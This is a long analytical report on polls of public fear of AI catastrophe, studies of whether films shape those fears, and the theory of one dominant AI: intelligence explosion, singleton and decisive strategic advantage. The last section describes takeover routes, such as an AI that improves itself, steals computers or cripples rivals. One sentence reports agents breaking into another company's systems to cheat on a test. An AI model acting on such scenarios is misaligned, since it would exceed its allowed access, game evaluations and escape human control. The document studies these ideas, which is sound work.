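Pollsters can measure a fear by waiting for people to mention it, by naming it and asking people to rate it, or by making them choose between it and something else. AI catastrophe looks like a minor fear by the first method, a serious one by the second, and something in between by the third.

Three surveys from before the autumn help show the range. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In March 2026, YouGov asked about technology in general.

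| Survey | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Likelihood that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
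| YouGov, March 2026 | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Which is the greater worry, human misuse or autonomous agents | 33% chose agents |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likelihood that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | The two most important issues | 6% included AI |

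Some of the differences could reflect real changes in opinion, since the surveys span almost a year. But that cannot explain why the Yahoo survey found about twice as many people expecting disaster as The Argument did seven months later. "Destroy humanity" may sound less final than "extinct", and one survey sampled adults while the other sampled registered voters.

The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Some people will answer based on how likely they think the event is, and others on how terrible it would be. A parent can be very concerned about a child being kidnapped while knowing that it almost never happens. In an older YouGov survey about nine possible causes of human extinction, the ranking by concern differed from the ranking by likelihood. AI ranked seventh for likelihood, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons.

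People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. In the Yahoo survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have thought both likely. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but few people with a settled view of AI's future would call both likely. Some of the 53% who expected AI to destroy humanity were probably also agreeing with an idea they had hardly considered.

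Another drawback of ratings is that respondents can express concern about every item without having to choose between them. In YouGov's March survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 76% about government surveillance. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, described in The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*, 77% feared that people would use AI to sow political chaos and 71% that it would permanently eliminate too many jobs. Ratings also cover only the dangers that researchers list. The Annenberg surveys asked about 13 areas of life, which did not include loss of control over AI. Answers were most negative on privacy, where 69% expected harm, followed by children's safety online and jobs.

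The results look very different when people can choose only two issues. A quarter of the voters in The Argument's survey thought AI would probably cause human extinction but left it out of their top two issues. Jain's title says they "don't care", which may be too harsh. They may doubt that their vote would matter, or they may have rent to pay this month and expect extinction to be decades away.

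Worries that people raise unprompted are probably the best guide to what is on their minds, but they are harder to collect and count. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, named jobs as his first concern and imagined self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night. Then he brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. A tick-box survey would have recorded his concern about jobs but not his mention of the film. He is only one man, whom a reporter chose to quote, but his answer shows how a film can be a person's most vivid picture of AI without being their main worry.

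Adding options changes policy answers too. Politico's pollsters offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. The difference between these results doesn't show that support for a pause collapsed within a fortnight.

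Which people appear most worried depends on the question. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country negatively, against 29% of heavy users. But in YouGov's survey of extinction threats, 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of people who never used it. The surveys were taken years apart, which may explain part of the contrast. Regular users may also find AI helpful today but, having seen what it can do, more easily imagine it becoming dangerous.

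### Experts and the public

A survey comparing experts with the public has the same problems. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated a random 15 of these on how likely, risky and beneficial they were, and on how positive they felt about each one overall.

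On the whole, experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when forming an overall opinion, so the disagreement is partly about values, and giving the public more facts about AI might not remove it. The two groups' views were close on AI making medical diagnoses and on criminals using AI, but further apart on AI deciding court cases or making political decisions.

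The design works well for mapping opinions across many topics but is weak for studying any one of them, because each participant rated only 15 statements. About 235 members of the public and only 25 experts rated the average statement. The overall gap between the two groups draws on all the ratings, so it is much more reliable than the expert view on a single statement, such as whether AI will consider humans a threat. The experts' lower risk ratings also don't show that they dismiss rogue AI, since most of the statements concern other things. Brauner and colleagues released the results in August 2025, so neither group had seen the incidents of 2026.

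A more basic limitation of the statement about AI considering humans a threat is that it presents AI as one being with an opinion about us. Someone who expects a disaster caused by thousands of agents that have no view of humanity would have to call the statement unlikely, and would then look unconcerned.

### Outside the United States

Public First polled more than 2,000 people for Politico in each of six countries: the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report on the results, between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51%. Americans were therefore fairly typical of the group, although 17% of them thought destruction almost certain, compared with a six-country average of 12%.

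Britain has the most varied evidence outside the United States. In a YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. People asked about the near future report other worries. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects, and one in five thought it would create civil unrest. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that 41% in the same research said they were afraid of AI. When the UK's official statistics office, ONS (2026), asked in June how AI could make people's own lives worse, 81% mentioned the difficulty of telling whether information is fake, 77% the use of personal data without consent and 63% cybercrime.

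YouGov has also used an AI system to interview Britons in open-ended conversations. YouGov sorted what participants wanted AI companies to know into 14 themes and found worries about trust, control and misuse alongside praise for help with everyday work. Participants had chosen to chat with an AI, so they do not represent the country, and the people most afraid of AI may well have stayed away.

Evidence from poorer countries mostly concerns general feelings about AI. In Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), an average of 50% of respondents across 32 countries said that products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with 62% in Britain. That nervousness could range from fear of a takeover to dislike of a bank's chatbot. Before the release of ChatGPT, Kelley and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 people in eight countries. According to Brauner and colleagues' summary, people in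 richer countries mainly expressed worry and a sense that AI was futuristic, while those in developing countries such as Nigeria and India were more enthusiastic. These results don't show how many Nigerians or Indians fear a rogue AI.

### What people picture

None of these polls asks how an AI takeover would happen, or whether one AI or many would carry it out. Quinnipiac comes closest, because it asks people to choose between human misuse and autonomous agents as the source of harm. But the plural "agents" could mean a coordinated swarm, thousands of unconnected programs or copies of a single system, so someone who imagines Skynet and someone who imagines the grid swarm would both choose that option.

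The pollsters also use different words for the danger. Quinnipiac asks about "future AI systems", CBS News about "AI models" and YouGov about "AI", which, as in headlines, could mean one system or many. Nobody can tell from the percentages whether the choice of words matters. A polling firm could find out by asking half of a sample about "an AI system" and the other half about "many AI systems working together".

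Polls measure how much people worry about AI far better than they measure what people imagine happening. The 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival might mostly imagine a single AI, or might have no particular picture in mind. To find out, pollsters would need to ask people to describe in their own words how AI might come to threaten humanity, before showing them any list of answers. Researchers could then classify the descriptions in the same way as film plots.

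## Whether fiction changes what people believe about AI

Films are often blamed for the fears of AI that polls record, and some researchers consider the link proven. Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024), in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, reviewed nine studies and concluded that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI. The media researcher Jenny Kitzinger was much more sceptical. According to *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, Pintér's (2026) Hungarian-language review of the research, she argued in 2010 that scientists can blame science fiction films for the public's worries about a new technology, and so dismiss those worries without answering them.

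Fiction could affect how much people fear AI, or what they picture when they think of a dangerous one. Someone may think of Skynet whenever AI comes up and still consider the idea absurd. Most researchers have measured fear of AI or support for it. There is less evidence about what people picture, but it suggests that films influence this more than they influence fear or support.

### Three routes from story to belief

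Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to media gradually shifts a person's picture of the real world. George Gerbner and colleagues developed it in the 1970s to explain the effects of television. For example, someone who watches police dramas every night for years may come to think that violent crime is more common than it is. The effect comes from repetition, so no single episode has to be persuasive.

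Later researchers applied the theory to particular genres. Applied to science fiction, it predicts that heavy viewers will come to expect whatever the genre usually shows. If AI characters are villains only about half the time, as Stat Significant estimated, years of viewing could push people both toward and away from seeing AI as a threat.

A second route is absorption in a narrative, which psychologists call transportation. A viewer absorbed in a story empathizes with the characters and is less inclined to dispute what the story implies. One film could be enough to change a belief, and the direction of the change should depend on how that film portrays AI. *2001* should make people warier of computers, while a film about a lovable robot should make them more willing to have one at home.

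A vivid example can also sway people because it comes to mind easily. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of a case, a habit they named the availability heuristic. Flying feels more dangerous after a plane crash in the news, for example. *The Terminator* provides a case of AI attacking humanity that even people who haven't seen the film can picture.

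| Route | Who should change most | When | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivation | People who watch the most science fiction | Over years | Heavy viewers are no more fearful than similar people who watch little |
| Absorption | People caught up in a particular story | After one film | A frightening film leaves viewers no more fearful than an unrelated one |
| Ease of recall | Anyone who has just had a reminder | Within minutes, then fading | A reminder makes no difference to people's answers |

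The routes can also work together. Years of viewing may stock a person's memory with examples that a reminder later brings up.

### Surveys of viewers

In one of the focus groups described in *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a participant had probably first picked up the idea of AI "from movies like Arnold Schwarzenegger", and took it to be a fantasy. People may remember where they first met an idea, but they are poor judges of how much a decades-old film affects what they think now. Researchers therefore usually ask about viewing habits and opinions separately and look for a link, rather than asking people directly whether films influenced them.

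Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, used a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 Americans to look for a link between entertainment and beliefs about AI. Only 228 respondents, about 19%, thought that AI could take over the world, and people who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to think so than others. They were more likely to think that AI could replace human jobs, with odds 1.39 times as high as other people's, but so were people who got their information from the news.

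About 24% of viewers who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically believed in an AI takeover, compared with 19% of those who thought the portrayals unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report a statistically significant relationship, but a gap of five points between groups of 455 and 175 people could easily be chance. Those who found the portrayals realistic were also more optimistic about the future of AI and much more likely to imagine feeling affection for an AI. Perhaps this group was both more hopeful and more fearful because some had WALL-E in mind and others Skynet.

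Nader and colleagues also ran focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, who watched clips from *Terminator 2* and other films. Only one participant called a doomsday scenario realistic, but did not expect one like Skynet. Instead, this participant expected someone to build a system that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another, which would wreck the world by accident while optimising some product, much as in Bostrom's paperclip example.

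Science fiction may even make people keener on a technology. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 US adults, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. This was despite television having shown uploaded minds being imprisoned and repeatedly electrocuted. Neither project involves rogue AI, but the result counts against the assumption that dark stories put people off the technologies in them.

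All these links are open to reverse causation. If a survey found that people who watch many films about hostile machines are more afraid of AI, the films may have frightened them, or people who were already worried may have chosen such films. Technology enthusiasts choose science fiction too, which could hide a real effect. Films might make these fans more nervous but still leave them calmer than everyone else.

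Age and education can also distort survey results. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), citing a 2017 study by Liang and Lee, note in *Envisioning AI futures* that younger and more educated people may be less afraid of AI. If these people also watch more or less science fiction than others, a survey could show a link between viewing and fear that the films did not cause.

Researchers can address some of this by surveying the same people twice. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed 1,936 US adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Both times they asked how far people supported AI development, public funding for AI research and a ban on AI.

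Watching science fiction predicted neither people's support for AI in March nor any change by the autumn, but people who followed technology news almost every day moved about a third of a point further towards support, on a five-point scale, than those who rarely did. News coverage of AI was mostly favourable at the time. Of 114 stories that Brewer and colleagues analysed, 55% presented AI as a tool of progress and 33% as dangerous or out of control.

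Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other influences. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans were more supportive of AI than people who rarely watched it. But among the fans, those who often talked about technology with friends and family were almost a point less supportive than those who hardly ever did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that menacing films may give people more to talk about than friendly ones. Together, these combinations explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in opinion, so they are more leads for further research than established effects.

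Comparing people with their own earlier answers misses any cultivation that decades of films had already produced by March 2020. An accumulated effect should still have appeared in the March answers as a difference between heavy and light viewers, and it didn't. However, the questions were about support for AI in general, and a person can support research funding while fearing an AI takeover.

These results are hard to reconcile with Duan and colleagues' conclusion. Their search terms included phrases such as "impact of negative stereotypes", and they admitted only studies that examined the influence of such stereotypes, so they probably missed work on friendly robots or on science fiction viewing in general. They also summarised the nine studies in words instead of combining the numbers, so their review gives no estimate of how much fear a negative portrayal adds.

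### Experiments

Random assignment avoids reverse causation because people who are already worried cannot choose whether they see a frightening message. But most experiments last a few minutes, so they test the effects of reminders and short messages much better than the effects of years of viewing.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published one of the first such experiments in 2018. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons called the weapons "killer robots", and opponents accused the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. Young and Carpenter explain in Good Authority, a political science publication, that they surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to find out whether the accusation was fair. They varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked everyone which of a list of hit films and series they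 had seen. Half the sample got this question before the questions about weapons, so that it reminded them of science fiction, and the other half got it afterwards.

Neither the phrase nor the reminder changed attitudes significantly in the sample as a whole. With only about 500 people in each half, the experiment could have missed a shift of a few percentage points, but not a large one. Carpenter had similarly found in an earlier survey that support for a ban campaign was no different when the question used its actual name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, instead of a neutral description. When Young and Carpenter let people explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill.

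Keen science fiction viewers were the exception. They opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and more strongly still if they had just gone through the list of films. Their greater opposition could have causes other than the films, because they chose how much science fiction to watch. The extra opposition after the reminder is better evidence, because people were randomly chosen to get the list first, although it comes from a small part of the sample. This result fits the idea that a reminder works mainly on people who have seen many such films.

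Frightening pictures may similarly strengthen a message that is already there. Brewer and colleagues summarise an experiment that Bingaman and colleagues published in 2021. Participants read a text that presented AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box. Some saw pictures of benign helper robots, and others saw menacing ones such as Skynet and Ultron, the robot villain of an *Avengers* film. Support for AI was lowest among people who got the alarming text with the menacing pictures, and highest among those who got the hopeful text with the benign ones.

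The wording mattered as well as the pictures. People who read the hopeful text supported AI more than those who read the alarming one, so the picture of Skynet can't fully explain the gap between the two extreme groups. A picture of a Terminator may do little to frighten readers when it appears above a calm article about medical software, but it may do more above a warning from an AI company.

Showing people an entire film is harder, and few researchers have tried it. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 young adults to watch either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief who befriends his service robot, or a comedy about a man who claims to have built a time machine. They excluded anyone who already knew either film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterwards of what humanlike robots are. People with a clearer idea felt more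 connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern remained two weeks later.

This is the best evidence here that a single story can have a lasting effect, though it comes from fewer than 30 people per film. Participants were randomly assigned a film, but not a feeling of connection to robots, so the later steps could partly reflect differences between the participants. The film was also a friendly one. To test whether films cause fear in the same way, researchers would need to show one group *The Terminator* and another an ordinary thriller, and question both groups again weeks later.

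Far-fetched settings may weaken the effect. Rapp and colleagues (2014), as described by Appel and colleagues, found that people used information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from more ordinary stories. Viewers may keep what they learn from a story about killer machines from the future apart from what they know about computers.

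The largest experiments used news headlines to test a common complaint from critics of rogue AI stories, that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. Several of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had such worries about popular stories. One argued that the vivid thought experiments in books on superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. This argument is based on ease of recall and assumes that worrying about one danger leaves less worry for another.

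In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that such narratives do distract people, using three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks without lowering concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms throughout.

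People can evidently worry about extinction and biased algorithms at once. But newspaper space and politicians' time are limited in a way that worry apparently is not, and the experiments could not show whether extinction stories take up space and time that would otherwise go to present harms. They do show that a few headlines can raise fear of catastrophe, at least for the length of a survey.

Young and Carpenter's film list had no such effect on most people. The two results come from different years and different questions, and the headline experiments were ten times larger, so they could detect smaller changes. The difference may also be real, because people read headlines as claims about the world but know that *The Terminator* is fiction.

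### How people reason with films

Interviews are a poor way to measure how common an effect is, but they can show how people use a film they remember. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22, before ChatGPT arrived, and 30 in 2024–25, after it. None studied science or technology, and only 15 liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future involving robots and AI, and then a very good one, whether or not either was likely. They asked separately what the student expected to happen.

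The students found bad futures easy to imagine. Many named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*, and about a third of the sample used a title as shorthand for a whole scenario. One described a bad future simply as "Like the Matrix!" Good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with robots that wash the dishes and houses that respond to a voice. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap". They think that even people who would like to imagine a good future with AI lack ready-made stories about one.

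The students expected much milder outcomes than the ones they feared. Only two of the 60 thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most believed that films take a real problem and exaggerate it. They thought the extreme scenarios were unlikely, or 100 or 200 years away. One student first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection she didn't expect things to turn out that way.

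Ease of recall might affect people's first reaction without changing their considered opinion. They first think of an image from a film, then correct for it. In a quick survey, people may not get as far as the correction, which could be one reason polls find so many people willing to call the destruction of humanity likely.

Students did not always notice how films influenced their thinking. Eight of them said that science fiction had not affected them, but seven of those eight brought it up unprompted. Others had absorbed the stories second-hand from jokes, friends and the internet. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. But mentioning a film doesn't prove that it shaped a belief. A person who already feared losing control of machines might mention *The Terminator* because the listener will understand the reference at once. The interviewers had also asked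 about "robots", a word likely to bring robot films to mind.

A few of the students found films about AI so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about the technology. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect. They also describe people dismissing a real concern because it sounds like a film. If that is common, fiction could lower fear as well as raise it.

After ChatGPT appeared, students relied less on films. In the earlier interviews, many had no direct experience of advanced AI, and some mentioned only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't consider advanced. By 2024–25, many had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Some felt that using AI had shown them how films exaggerate, while others thought that AI's fluent conversation made the films more believable. Different students took part each time, and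 news coverage had also changed, so personal experience may not fully explain the shift.

According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Americans' views of AI science did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even as more of them used AI. Experience may be replacing films as the source of people's images of AI without making them less worried.

Students at SWPS University in Poland looked for the influence of films in the metaphors people use. They analysed science fiction films and series, and used the Zaltman Metaphor Elicitation Technique, a market research method for uncovering the basic images behind people's thinking about a subject. Their supervisor, the sociologist Kuba Piwowar, concluded that ideas about the future of AI surprisingly often follow those of novelists and screenwriters instead of business analysts.

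The project also drew on face-to-face interviews with a representative sample of 1,008 Poles in May 2023. The most common worry, at 48%, was AI taking on human form. Almost as many people feared that AI would come to act independently of us (47%) and that people and machines would grow close (45%). The fear of AI in human form is hard to trace to the AI products of 2023, most of which were text interfaces, but it matches many films. However, the films and the fear may both draw on a worry about artificial humans that is much older than film. Pintér compares modern AI stories with the Greek myths of Talos, a bronze giant who guarded Crete, and Pygmalion, a sculptor who fell in love with his own statue.

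### Argument as a rival explanation

Arguments can also change what people believe about AI, without any story about killer robots. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The event lasted about an hour and included a conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who put counterarguments to Soares. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and afterwards how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

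Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. Those who knew only a little about the subject moved most, with nine of the 15 raising their estimate and none lowering it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

The respondents were far from typical. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Although the answers were anonymous, some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who helped write up the results. Even so, the pattern by familiarity is what we would expect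 if people were responding to reasons they had not heard before. A wish to please the speaker would probably have affected the experts' answers too.

A person who says in 2026 that AI might destroy humanity may be drawing on a film, a headline, a book or a conversation about any of them. Researchers who ask only about viewing habits could attribute to films a fear that came from an argument people had read or heard, particularly since those interested in AI may seek out both films and arguments about it.

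### How much fear, and of what

The evidence that fiction makes people more afraid of AI overall is weak. In the 2020 panel, people who watched a lot of science fiction were no less supportive of AI than others, and most Americans' views on autonomous weapons did not change when they were reminded of films. The clearest signs of an effect appear among keen fans and when pictures accompany an alarming text. Headlines and arguments about the real world have changed opinions more reliably, at least in the short term.

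None of this rules out an effect that everyone shares. Cultivation researchers compare heavy viewers with light ones, but a student who has never seen *The Terminator* still knows what happens in it. If a century of robot stories had made whole societies more nervous about AI, light viewers would be nervous too, and the comparison would not reveal the effect. Finding it would require a population that had never come across these stories, and there may not be one left.

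There is stronger evidence that films have shaped how people imagine AI. When Nader and colleagues asked for one word to describe AI, 36.7% of people gave an answer such as "robot" or "android". In *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*, Poles who were asked for examples of AI most often named a humanoid robot, an advanced computer and a self-driving car. These answers date from before ChatGPT, when few people had encountered a humanoid robot outside fiction, so fiction is the most likely source of the image.

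Few people, however, seem to think first of *The Terminator* when asked about AI in general. Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 29% mentioned robots and 11% mentioned science fiction of some kind, but only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Another 56 mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. The film came up far more readily in Budapest, where interviewers asked students for the worst future they could imagine, so it seems to be what many people picture when they think of AI going wrong.

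None of these researchers recorded whether people imagined one AI or many. One student in Budapest described a civil war between humans and robots, followed by a robot dictatorship. This could mean a single ruler with an army, as in *The Terminator*, or a society of machines that had agreed to fight together.

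## The theory of a single dominant AI

The picture of one AI taking over the world also has a theory behind it, which mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have developed since the 1950s. In this theory, AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each improvement speeds up the next. The first project to reach this point extends its lead over its rivals until nobody can stop its AI, and what happens to everyone else then depends on that AI's goals.

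### From the intelligence explosion to the singleton

In 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people quickly and at some stage "to take control", according to a timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, gave the best-known account of how this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but added that it would have to be docile enough to tell us how to control it.

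This argument, which Gizmodo calls a "simple and elegant proof", leaves out how large each improvement would be. A machine might design a slightly better successor, which finds the next step harder, and so on until progress stalls. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares the problem to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces fewer than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for AI, which is how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

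Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns diminish so steeply that millions of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one would. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy, and no single system contributes much of the total. In an "intelligence explosion", one AI rewrites its own software, buys or steals more computers, and becomes superintelligent before anyone can react.

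Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, partly because our ancestors' intelligence kept increasing without each step taking vastly longer than the one before. People then invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge or speed up their brains, whereas an AI could use its discoveries directly to improve its own design. The comparison with evolution makes an explosion more plausible, but evolution and engineering differ too much for us to infer the rate of return on an AI's improvements to itself.

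An intelligence explosion would not necessarily leave one AI in charge, because rivals might copy the leader's improvements. Yudkowsky points out that China's economy has grown faster than Australia's because China could import knowledge others had already produced. Chimpanzees could not catch up with early humans this way, because the useful genes did not cross between species. If AI projects keep their methods secret and their systems are too different to share improvements, the leading AI would be in the position of the early humans. Yudkowsky thinks that a project only seven days ahead could then gain enough power to shut down its competitors.

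The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this outcome a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A singleton could also contain many kinds of agents with different goals, so the term covers more than the picture of a single mind. Bostrom thought that a singleton could end arms races, but that if it turned bad, there would be no other power to intervene or to escape to. He thought it more likely than not that humanity or its descendants would eventually form one.

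In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the lead that could produce a singleton a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), members of an online reading group looked for historical examples. One suggested the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others objected that disease and local rebels had also helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI would have help too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, one of them advised by the AI.

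### The case made by Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise the last step, the AI's goals, most. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers do not know how to give an AI the goals they intend, so a superintelligence would pursue something else and people would be in its way. On the book's website, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* concludes that it makes no difference whether good or bad people win the race to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers lack the safety manuals and well-understood machine that the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear plant had. They also think that developers could not learn by trial and error, because the first serious failure would leave no chance to try again.

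Another page on the site, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, deals with the speed of AI progress. Human brains have much the same layout as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times larger, yet only humans have been to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that small improvements can sometimes produce an enormous change in ability, and that nobody knows how close AI is to such a threshold. They think a sudden takeoff is fairly likely, but their argument requires only that AIs keep improving until they surpass us. Someone could therefore reject the intelligence explosion and still accept the book's conclusion.

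Reviewers have mostly questioned the assumptions about goals. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts that a superintelligence able to carry out long-term plans, with no particular wish for people to live happily, would wipe out humanity, but argues that the book does too little to defend its other assumptions. Kraus's (2025) review for Lawfare is titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. In July 2026, agents broke into another company's systems, which fits the claim that developers do not get exactly the behaviour they want. However, those agents were trying to cheat on a test, which is very different from pursuing a goal incompatible with human survival.

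### The arithmetic of a lead

A lead in time is worth more when AI is improving quickly. If capability doubles every T months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower. The table applies this formula to a six-month lead, and its last column shows the lead needed for a 10,000-fold gap. KatjaGrace's reading group discussed a rough estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

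| Capability doubles every | Gap from a six-month lead | Lead needed for a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Week | About 67 million times | 3 months |
| Month | 64 times | 13 months |
| Three months | 4 times | 3 years 4 months |
| Six months | 2 times | 6 years 8 months |

By the same formula, a project seven days ahead would need to double its capability about every 13 hours to open a 10,000-fold gap. Yudkowsky's seven-day example therefore depends on extremely fast improvement, at least for a short time.

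The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant, so the ratio between leader and follower never changes, because the follower reaches every level L months later. The leader pulls away only if it starts improving faster before the follower does. The theory predicts this when AI does the research, since the project with the better AI speeds up first. If returns diminish instead, the follower gradually closes the gap.

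The formula also assumes that methods do not spread. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that appeared to match leading American ones at a fraction of the cost, despite US limits on chip exports. *Decisive Economic Advantage* warns against concluding that leads always disappear, because a company can match a rival's model without matching what the rival earns from it. A leader might use its income to stay ahead. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses historical cases to argue that even gradual progress could let one project dominate. The leader could hoard its own discoveries while paying for access to everyone else's.

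Finally, an AI would have to turn its capability into power. An AI that is 64 times better at designing software does not have 64 times as many factories or soldiers. One member of the reading group thought controlling a few vital things, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough to dominate. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would give a billion-dollar team only a modest fraction of world output. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal the world's. But leading AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, so they would need a smaller multiple to reach the same share.

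### What would favour or prevent a singleton

Beren Millidge, whose January 2026 essay compares worlds with one dominant AI and worlds with many, treats the outcome as depending on several conditions.

| Condition | Favours a singleton | Works against one |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over rivals | Long | Short, as in a close race |
| Returns on self-improvement | Steady or increasing | Diminishing |
| Doubling time | Much shorter than the lead | As long as the lead, or longer |
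| Attack and defence | The leader can quickly cripple its rivals | Rivals can protect their computers and staff |
| Rivals' response | They stay divided | They unite against the leader |

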